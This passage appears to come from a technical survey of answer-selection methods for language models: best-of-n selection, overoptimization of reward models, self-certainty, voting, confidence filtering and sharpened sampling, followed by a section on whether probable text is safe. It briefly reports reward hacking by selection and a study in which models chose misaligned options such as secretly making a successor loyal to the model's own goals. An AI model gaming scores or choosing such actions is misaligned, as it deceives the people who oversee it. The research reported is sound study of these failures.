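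Suppose that 60% of a model's answers to a question are correct and 38% are ordinary errors, which all score lower than the correct answers. The other 2% are repetitive loops, which score highest. Selection succeeds if the n samples contain no loop and are not all ordinary errors:

accuracy(n) = 0.98ⁿ − 0.38ⁿ

The table compares this with two variations. In one, there are no loops and all the errors score low, so accuracy is 1 − 0.4ⁿ. In the other, a quarter of the errors are fluent enough to score the same as the correct answers, and the rest score low.

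| Samples | 2% loops | No loops | Some fluent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 85% |
| 8 | 85% | 99.9% | 86% |
| 16 | 72% | almost 100% | 86% |
| 64 | 27% | almost 100% | 86% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 86% |

A randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one 95% of the time in the example with loops and 87.5% of the time in the example with fluent errors, counting ties as half. The score is better by this measure in the example with loops, but selection in that example eventually fails completely as n grows.

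As n grows, selecting by total log-probability eventually picks the mode, the single most probable text, so accuracy on each question approaches either 0% or 100%. This can require a very large n. The empty translation of the headline about Thailand has a probability of about 1 in 2,700, so a developer would need roughly 1,900 samples for an even chance of drawing it. With 64 samples or fewer, accuracy depends much more on the most probable few percent of answers than on the mode.

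A developer who plans to use 64 samples should therefore check the accuracy of answers scoring in the top 1% or 2%. This takes a lot of labelled answers. In the example with loops, 50 random answers would include no loop 36% of the time.

In Iyengar's data, how often the highest-scoring answer was right varied widely between tasks. One score combined the results of many weak verifiers. On MATH500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from 4 to 64 samples was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that model judges accepted. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from using a single judge call per answer.

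The formula is harder to use for prediction because it requires a good estimate of the rarest, highest scores. On a set of software-repair tasks, replacing the measured upper end of the scores with that of a normal distribution turned a 5-point overestimate of accuracy into a 7-point underestimate. A simple curve fitted to the results for small n made better predictions than the formula.

### Competition between the best right and wrong answers

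In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study the same process by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Selection succeeds when the correct answer scores higher. If a model answers correctly with probability p, n samples contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones.

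If scores follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly:

μ + σ × √(2 log m)

For small m, the average μ matters most. As m grows, the square root grows without limit, so the group whose scores are more spread out eventually wins. This gives four patterns:

| Higher average score | More spread-out scores | Accuracy as n grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
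| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the top-scoring output comes more and more often from the group with the higher average as n grows. Accuracy can instead level off between 0% and 100% if both groups keep producing some of the top scores. With normal distributions, this happens only if the two groups have the same average and spread.

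Yano and colleagues call the second pattern reward hacking. They estimate the n at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp( (μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_correct)²) )

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 7 if the standard deviation of wrong answers is 1.5, and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether more samples start to reduce accuracy almost at once or only at a scale few developers would use.

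Even when correct answers come to score highest as n grows, accuracy can rise slowly. If a program could recognise every correct answer, the error rate would be (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. That rate falls exponentially. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect score, the error rate can fall only as a power of n. If it falls as 1/√n, for example, halving it takes four times as many samples.

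They tested the theory on artificial normal scores, where all four patterns appeared as predicted and accuracy peaked near n*. They also tested it on real scores, using six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model that answered it. Correct answers had the higher average in 89% of cases. In 71%, correct answers had the higher average and wrong answers had the wider spread, which are the conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall.

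But average accuracy over all problems did not fall. The table gives the percentage of correct selections for one of the reward models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2. "Early stopping" is a method Yano and colleagues propose for avoiding the decline.

| | n = 32 | n = 1,024 | n = 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All problems | 31.5 | 33.7 | 34.3 |
| All problems, early stopping | 31.5 | 33.7 | 35.0 |
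| Problems with reward hacking | 19.0 | 16.4 | 5.7 |
| The same, early stopping | 19.0 | 17.7 | 11.6 |

A benchmark average can therefore keep rising while accuracy on some problems collapses. The results also suggest that more problems meet the conditions for a fall than are observed to fall, perhaps because n* is far above 8,192 for many of them. The normal distribution only roughly describes real scores. For one reward model, the scores of correct answers passed a test for a normal distribution in 47% of cases, compared with 81% for a more flexible, skewed distribution.

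Early stopping needs no answer key. After at least 32 samples, a program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average represents the correct answers. If the one with the lower average is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*, the program stops sampling and returns the best answer so far. This saved 32% of the samples at the largest budget in the table. But on the problems with reward hacking, it recovered only part of the loss and did worse than always stopping at 32 samples would have.

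Log-probability cannot exceed zero, so it is not normally distributed, but the theory does not require normal scores. When scores have an upper limit, the effect of increasing n depends on whether correct or wrong answers are concentrated closer to that limit. Repetitive loops score very close to it because each repeat is almost certain given the last one. Early stopping would be risky here because, if loops formed the higher-scoring group, the program would classify them as correct.

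### How far selection can move the output

Selection can return an answer only if that answer appears among the n samples, so selection can make any answer at most n times as likely as in a single sample. If a model gives a certain answer once in a million samples, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million.

Researchers usually measure the overall change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the model's probability of writing answer y and q(y) the probability that selection returns it, then:

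KL = sum over all answers of q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

This is the average, over the returned answers, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplied each answer's probability. If selection doubled the probability of every returned answer, the average is log 2, or about 0.69.

Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n selection as log n − (n − 1)/n. The formula comes from a simple case:

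1. Suppose that every answer has a different score and that each one is so rare that no answer appears twice. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's output that scores lower.
2. A random sample is equally likely to have any rank. The highest of n ranks has a probability density of n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer with rank u.
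3. The average logarithm of that factor among the winners is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

The result is 0.64 for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16, 3.17 for 64 and 5.91 for 1,000. It depends only on n, so it is the same for a good score and a useless one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Real models can repeat an answer, which leaves fewer distinct answers to choose from. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection returns the higher-scoring output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit.

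The formula is accurate when duplicates are unlikely, which is the case if n² times the probability of the most common answer is far below 1. Selecting by likelihood can break this condition even at small n, because the answers it favors are the ones most likely to recur. Beirami and colleagues used log-probability to score answers from an instruction-trained Gemma model. For questions with little variety in their answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already much too high at about 20 samples. On such questions, accuracy may level off simply because further samples repeat earlier answers.

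Beirami and colleagues also prove that the selected answer scores higher than a fresh random one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting ties as half. This is because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest. The limit is 80% for 4 samples, 94% for 16 and 98% for 64, so most of the possible improvement by this measure comes from the first few samples.

People often take a small KL divergence as a sign that a model has kept its original abilities, but it doesn't guarantee good answers. In the example with loops, best-of-64 raises the share of loops from 2% to 73%, even though the KL divergence is at most 3.17.

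### When selection pursues a reward model too far

Accuracy can also fall as n grows when a reward model scores the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this overoptimization, where optimizing for the score beyond some point produces worse answers.

Measuring this with human raters would require a great many ratings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the earlier paper avoided collecting them. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on preference labels from the gold model. They could then select answers with a proxy and check the results with the gold model. Overoptimization persisted, though larger proxies and more training data reduced it.

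Larger models wrote better answers overall but gained less from selection. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score was very similar whatever the model's size.

The 2022 paper also compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn a higher score. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had improved the answers less and overoptimized them less. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize for a score.

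Some of the researchers behind the sharpening experiments later worked out why the best n is limited. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the selected answer can fall short of a good one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is:

shortfall ≲ C/n + √(n × ε²)

C measures how rarely the language model writes good answers. If the aim is to match the model's own correct answers, and it answers correctly with probability p, then C is 1/p. ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. Drawing more samples shrinks the first term because a good answer is more likely to appear, but it enlarges the second because an answer that the reward model badly overrates is also more likely to appear.

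Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and is perfect except on one answer in 2,500, which it overrates by 0.5. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001. But a batch of 2,500 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer, and selection may well return it. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of about this size occur in the worst cases, so the second term isn't just the result of a loose calculation.

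Training a reward model on more human ratings can lower the score it gives to repetitive loops. Perplexity can't be corrected by measuring it more accurately, because the model already computes its own probabilities exactly and still assigns loops a high probability.

### Limiting how far selection pursues the score

The simplest remedy is to remove the bad answers before selection, if a program can recognise them. In the example, accuracy then approaches 100% as n grows, instead of falling to zero. Kang and colleagues' filter may be one reason their accuracy with perplexity levelled off instead of falling.

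Huang and colleagues propose a more general method, which limits how much selection can favour any answer:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Choose the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Accept answers at random with a probability proportional to their weight, and return the first one accepted.

A higher β makes the method more cautious. Suppose ordinary errors score 0, correct answers 0.8 and loops 1, and all three occur in the same proportions as before. With β at 0.5, the cut-off is 0, and the method returns a correct answer about 96% of the time and a loop 4% of the time. These figures hardly change as n grows, whereas ordinary best-of-64 would be right only 27% of the time.

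In practice, the benefit depended on the reward model. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using 8,192 samples per question from Phi-3-Mini. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers, first for best-of-n and then for the cautious method with the best β.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
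| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The cautious method prevented most of the damage from the weakest reward model and made little difference with Llama-RM. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and choosing the best β after seeing the results favours the cautious method. Still, even 8,192 samples did no harm with the better reward models.

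Another option is to set a pass mark for the score and choose at random among the answers that pass. Iyengar proves that, for a given question and pass mark, accuracy then never falls as n grows. It approaches the share of correct answers among those that pass. If the pass mark in the example excludes only the ordinary errors, that share is 60 out of 62, or 97%. But this method ignores useful differences between high scores. With at least two attempts at the software-repair tasks, picking the top-scoring answer beat every pass mark that Iyengar tried.

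A pass mark also allows a system to return nothing when no candidate reaches it. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, tested this with a very small Gemma model that was meant to continue film reviews with positive text. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true quality. As n rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of bad texts that the reward model rated as acceptable rose from 104 to 210.

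Rho and Lee then drew the samples in two batches of 16, stopped if a sample passed, and allowed the system to give no answer. They raised the pass mark with the number of samples, from 0.26 for 4 to 0.75 for 32, because the highest of many scores is more likely to be high by luck. Bad acceptances fell to 63, while average quality dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Developers can also combine several reward models, so that an answer has to score well with more than one. This works best when the models make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to MATH500 problems. Combining perplexities from several language models would probably have the same weakness, since a repetitive loop is predictable to almost any of them.

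## Other scores built from the same samples

Average log-probability uses only the probability of the sampled token at each position. The model also computes probabilities for the tokens that were not sampled, and the n finished answers may agree or disagree with one another. Several methods use this additional information to choose an answer without training a judge.

### Self-certainty

Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform, meaning from giving every token the same probability. For an answer of m tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens:

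self-certainty = −(1/(m × V)) × sum over all positions i and all tokens j of log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. The score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's. It is zero if all tokens are equally likely and rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few of them.

Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of four tokens, where the program picks the first token at both positions:

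| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Log-probability of the picked token | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 1.32 |

The two positions have the same effect on perplexity, but self-certainty is higher at the second, where the model gives two tokens almost no probability. The formula weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the score depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens.

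Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty, unlike perplexity, was lower for the steps after the mistake in the earlier quadratic equation example than for the same stage of a correct solution. They also found that it had almost no relation to response length and was low for responses without an answer.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* supports using more than one token per position. Across five reasoning models, self-certainty computed from the 20 most probable tokens at each position was higher for a correct response than for a wrong response to the same question 61.5% of the time. For a score based on only the most probable token, the figure was 52.8%. Even 61.5% is a weak signal, and for one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, the figure for self-certainty was only 52.9%.

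Digits, punctuation and mathematical symbols have higher certainty than ordinary words, so a response can get a higher self-certainty score just because it contains more formulas. Kim and Kim averaged self-certainty with two other scores in their experiment with disrupted reasoning, so their doubts about local fluency apply to it too.

On the MATH test, picking the response with the highest self-certainty from 64 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responses gave the right answer 56.7% of the time. Taking the first response that contained an answer was right 49.1% of the time, and majority voting over the same 64 responses was right 63.4% of the time.

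### Majority voting and its ceiling

Majority voting works better because it estimates the probability of a final answer instead of the probability of one text:

p(answer) = sum of p(text) over all texts that end in that answer

If 40 of 64 solutions end in 12, the estimated probability of 12 is 0.625. In the earlier lightning example, voting would return the correct answer instead of the false proverb if a program could group the five correct wordings by their shared meaning. Semantic entropy relies on the same kind of grouping.

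Voting can need many samples when the top two answers are close in probability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, define Δ as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the next most probable one. After n samples, the correct answer's expected lead is nΔ votes, while random variation in the lead grows in proportion to √n, so voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Best-of-n selection needs only about 1/Δ if its score always ranks the correct answer highest, because one correct sample is then enough. If Δ is 0.05, voting needs roughly 400 samples and best-of-n selection roughly 20. This advantage doesn't carry over to likelihood selection, because log-probability is far from a perfect score.

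If Δ is negative, adding samples makes voting less accurate. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote converges to the model's most common answer as n grows. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.4, the correct answer has 0.3, and the rest is spread thinly over many other answers. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, even though at least one of the 100 is almost certain to be correct.

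Over a whole benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of questions for which the most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this ceiling in data that other researchers had released:

| Model and test | Samples per problem | Coverage | Voting accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH500 | 256 | 88% | 45% |

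On MATH500, majority voting stopped improving by about 64 samples. The correct answer had more than half the votes on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, it won with less than half because the errors were spread over many answers.

A set of sampled responses may not contain a correct answer, especially if the set is small. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), three open reasoning models each answered 150 competition mathematics questions. A majority vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 responses was correct in 43% of cases (confidence interval 32% to 56%). No method of choosing among the responses could have corrected the other 57%.

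Ma and Zhang then tested whether new evidence could correct the vote. They drew eight more responses from the same model and overruled the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. This rarely happened, and never when they required seven to agree. Asking the model to write eight programs and running them worked better. When they required at least six programs to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 questions without overturning any correct ones.

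### Weighting the votes

A vote counts a hesitant response as much as a confident one. Kang and colleagues therefore rank the n responses by self-certainty and give the response at rank r this many votes:

votes = (n − r + 1)ᵖ

If p is 0, this is ordinary majority voting. If p is very large, the most certain response's answer always wins. Suppose six responses, from most to least certain, end in 7, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 15, and the correct answer is 12. Selecting by self-certainty alone gives 7, and majority voting gives 15. With p at 1, the responses get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 12 wins with 9 votes, while 7 and 15 get 6 each.

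The table gives the percentage of correct answers with p set to 1.2. The model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct except in the last row, which uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Test and number of samples | First answer | Most self-certain | Majority vote | Rank-weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench-Math, 32 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| GSM8K, 64 | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
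| MATH, 64 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Predicting a program's output, 64 | 42.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.9 |
| MATH, medium difficulty, 64 | 81.4 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from voting, and the ranking adds less than a percentage point. Raising p to 2 lowered accuracy on MATH to 60.0%. The best p rose from about 0.5 with 8 samples to 1.2 with 64, so a developer would have to tune it. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* found a similar pattern with 256 responses per question from newer reasoning models. Choosing the most self-certain response gave the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 78.7% for majority voting and 79.6% for rank-weighted voting.

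Averaging self-certainty over the responses that share an answer works much worse. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64. The average ignores how many responses reached an answer, so an answer that appears only once can be selected if its score happens to be high. More samples produce more of these one-off answers.

Suppose 30 responses give the correct answer, and their average score is one standard deviation above the average for wrong responses. If scores follow a normal distribution and two wrong answers appear once each, there is a 29% chance that at least one of them scores above the correct answer's average. With 20 such answers, the chance is 97%. Picking the single most certain response reduces this problem, because any of the 30 correct responses could also score high by chance. Adding up each answer's scores instead of averaging them takes the number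 of responses into account again, and this was right 63.5% of the time with 64 samples, almost the same as majority voting.

### Estimation error and model error

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, offer a theory of when to count answers and when to use the model's probabilities. They treat each method as a way of estimating the probability p of an answer. Let p̂ be the estimate, and let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the estimate is right on average, its expected squared error has two parts:

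average of (p̂ − c)² = average of (p̂ − p)² + (p − c)²

The first part is the estimation error, which comes from having only n samples. The second is the model error, which would remain even with unlimited samples.

For majority voting, the estimation error is p(1 − p)/n. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6, this is 0.015 with 16 samples and about 0.004 with 64, while the model error is 0.16 in both cases. Voting can still choose correctly when the model error is large, since an answer with a probability of 0.6 will win almost every large vote.

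Scoring single texts by their probability produces different errors. Zhou and colleagues call this method perplexity, although their formula uses total probability. The program can compute the exact probability of any text it has drawn, so the only uncertainty is whether it will draw the text at all. The chance of missing a text with probability p in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls exponentially as n grows, but it falls quickly only if p is fairly large. After 64 samples, the chance is about 0.1% for a text with a probability of 0.1 and almost 100% for one with a probability of one in a million, and most long solutions are far less probable than that. The model error is also large, because a correct solution with a tiny probability is scored as almost certainly wrong.

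Their own method tries to combine the advantages of both:

1. Remove improbable solutions. A program fits two overlapping distributions to the probabilities of the samples and discards those that more likely belong to the lower one. It keeps any solution whose probability is above the average.
2. Group the remaining solutions by final answer.
3. Add up the model's probabilities for the distinct solutions in each group, instead of counting them, and return the answer with the highest total.

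A single solution could in theory dominate such a total, since a difference of 10 in log-probability is a factor of about 22,000 in probability. The method still did slightly better than voting in the main experiment, which used InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B with 64 samples per problem on MATH and 128 on the other tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Single most probable solution | Majority vote | Combined method |
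| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 47.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| MathOdyssey | 27.4 | 28.3 | 31.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| AIME | 6.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Average | 21.9 | 24.8 | 26.1 |

The combined method improved accuracy, but its larger benefit was saving computation. It matched the best result of majority voting with 50% to 71% fewer samples.

The gain in accuracy depends on the model. With DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, it was only 0.04 percentage points on MATH. With newer reasoning models and 256 responses per question, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* found that the combined method was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.7% for majority voting.

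### Confidence over part of the reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per response, so an average over the whole text can hide a short stretch of low confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore score parts of a response. They measure confidence at each token much as self-certainty does, but use only the most probable tokens. They then average it over a sliding window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. A response's score can be the average of its lowest-confidence 10% of windows, the value of its lowest-confidence window, or its "tail confidence", the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

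A program keeps the top 10% or 90% of responses by this score, then takes a vote among them weighted by confidence. The table shows some results for tail confidence with 512 responses per problem, as the percentage of math competition problems answered correctly.

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Keeping 90% | Keeping 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
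| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Discarding responses changes accuracy much more than weighting them does. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 responses and weighted each by its average confidence, accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of majority voting. Keeping only the most confident 10% can produce large gains, but it fails when a model is confidently wrong. The well-known result of 99.9% on AIME 2025 is a gain over voting of less than one of the test's 30 problems.

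The method can also save computation. A program can stop generating a response as soon as its confidence drops below a threshold set from 16 complete responses, and stop drawing new responses once the answers mostly agree. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this cut the number of tokens by 84.7%, while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

Later tests found smaller benefits. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 responses per question and found that these scores barely changed the result of majority voting, except when keeping only 10% of the responses left too few votes (about 13, compared with 51 in the original experiment). In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, keeping the top 10% of responses ranked by tail confidence raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 79.3%, while ranking them by their least confident windows lowered it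 to 77.5%.

The same paper explains why it is better to score the end of a response. It measured certainty by the gap in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable. Over the first 1,000 tokens, this gap separated right from wrong responses to the same question no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50%. Over the last 1,000, the AUROC was 63%. The early tokens did indicate which questions would be hard for the model.

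The researchers used both findings in a program that draws responses until 32 have a sufficiently certain opening, up to a limit of 256, and then weights the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens. It was right 79.5% of the time and used 17.6% of the tokens needed for a vote over 256 responses. Most of the reduction in tokens comes from drawing fewer responses, since a plain vote over 32 was right 78.3% of the time and used even fewer tokens.

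### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

The methods above all choose among ordinary samples. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Aayush Karan and Yilun Du instead sample from the power distribution described earlier, which sharpens the probabilities of complete texts.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token without considering what can follow it. Suppose a model can write three two-token texts, "ab" with a probability of 0.4 and "ba" and "bb" with 0.3 each. The most probable text is "ab", but the more probable first token is "b", at 0.6. The table shows how often a program would write "ab":

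| Method | Frequency of "ab" |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 40% |
| Temperature of 0.25 | 16% |
| Power distribution with a power of 4 | 61% |

Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require the probability of every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
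3. The program compares the probabilities of the two versions, after correcting for how likely the model was to propose each one. It always accepts the new version if the comparison favours it, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that falls as the comparison gets worse.
4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

The table compares this method with sampling at a low temperature. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to its own, adjusted for length. Each cell gives the low-temperature result first.

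| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0 / 74.8 | 51.2 / 57.3 | 35.3 / 38.9 | 2.1 / 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 / 70.6 | 52.4 / 62.2 | 30.3 / 31.8 | 5.3 / 8.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.8 / 50.8 | 58.5 / 73.2 | 29.3 / 36.4 | 18.2 / 17.7 |

These substantial gains show that lowering the temperature misses some good answers to which the model assigns high probability. But the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, and a developer could instead use those tokens to draw nine responses and take a vote.

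Newer versions are more efficient. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the model's ordinary one mainly at a few clustered points where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. Their sampler concentrates its rewriting there instead of choosing positions at random. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that works on several texts in parallel. It ran 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well as the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons.

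The method remains weak on harder problems. It did no better than greedy decoding on the AIME tests in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. The same tests included a variant that rewrote text only at positions chosen by a small classifier. Its single responses were right 9.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, and its coverage over 16 responses was 24.2%, compared with 30.0%. The variant therefore lost variety without becoming more accurate.

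### Text without a final answer

Most of these methods don't work directly on essays, advice or stories. Majority voting, rank-weighted voting, the combined method of Zhou and colleagues, and the final vote in *Deep Think with Confidence* all need an automatic way to tell when two answers agree. For computer code, Zhou and colleagues ran the generated programs on test cases and grouped those that behaved alike, but essays have no equivalent of a test case. With this grouping, the combined method was the most accurate of those they compared on three programming tests.

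In universal self-consistency, the model reads all its responses and picks the most consistent one. This can work on any text, but it depends on the model's ability to compare many responses at once. Kang and colleagues found that with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.3% with 8 responses to 85.7% with 64. On a programming test, the method did worse than greedy decoding with the Llama model but better with the larger Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

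Self-certainty can rank any set of responses. Selecting responses by self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both models on that programming test, and worked better as n grew. Kang and colleagues call the test open-ended because correct programs can differ in wording. But a computer can still check whether a program works, so their result doesn't show that self-certainty can pick the better of two essays.

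Sampling from the power distribution also works on any text. On AlpacaEval 2, which includes requests such as film reviews and recommendations, it beat low-temperature sampling for two of the three models. However, the judge was a language model, and such judges tend to favour predictable text, which this method produces.

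## Whether probable text is safe

A model's probability for an answer depends on what tends to follow the prompt, and the calculation includes no measure of harm. The most predictable text can be a threat in a crime novel or a polite refusal from an aligned model. Whether probable text is safe therefore depends on the training data, any later training and the prompt.

### When harmful text is probable

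*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) measured how often ordinary web text leads base models to write something toxic, meaning roughly a comment rude enough to make people leave a discussion. The researchers split about 100,000 web sentences in half and used the first halves as prompts. GPT-2 continued each prompt 25 times, and a commercial classifier scored the continuations. The researchers also further trained copies of GPT-2 on either non-toxic or toxic documents. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

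| Version of GPT-2 | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 88% | 48% |
| After more training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| After more training on toxic text | 96% | 77% |

Both the training text and the prompt greatly affected how toxic the output was. *GLaM* (2021), on a large Google model, likewise reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. Choosing more predictable text after a hostile prompt could therefore make the output more hostile.

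Toxic text is usually improbable after an innocuous prompt, but it turns up if one draws enough samples. A developer who draws 25 candidates from the original model for a non-toxic prompt will get at least one toxic continuation about 48% of the time. If all non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, that would correspond to only about 2.6% of single samples being toxic. The selection score then determines whether a user sees a toxic candidate.

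Training data also affects which actions models choose for an AI system. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They gave the base models scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor system loyal to the model's own goals. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well, the figure was 9%. With documents about AI systems behaving badly, it was 51%.

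Those documents covered the same scenarios as the questions. On questions without matching documents, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but the bad ones had no effect. The models chose between written options, so these figures don't measure how often they would take such actions.

Later training can make refusals probable. *Prefix Probing* (2025) uses this to detect harmful requests. It compares the probabilities a model gives to a few typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers, assuming that refusals become more probable after a harmful request. Other defences, including a baseline in *SafeAligner* (2024), compute the perplexity of the prompt. This can flag unnatural strings of characters but not a harmful request in ordinary prose.

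### Comparing harmless and harmful answers

A direct test is to give a model a question with a harmless and a harmful answer and see which it finds more probable. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote about 200 pairs of better and worse answers, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. The answers often differed greatly in length, so instead of the average probability per token the researchers used a measure they call empirical mutual information:

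I(a, q) = log P(a | q) − log P(a)

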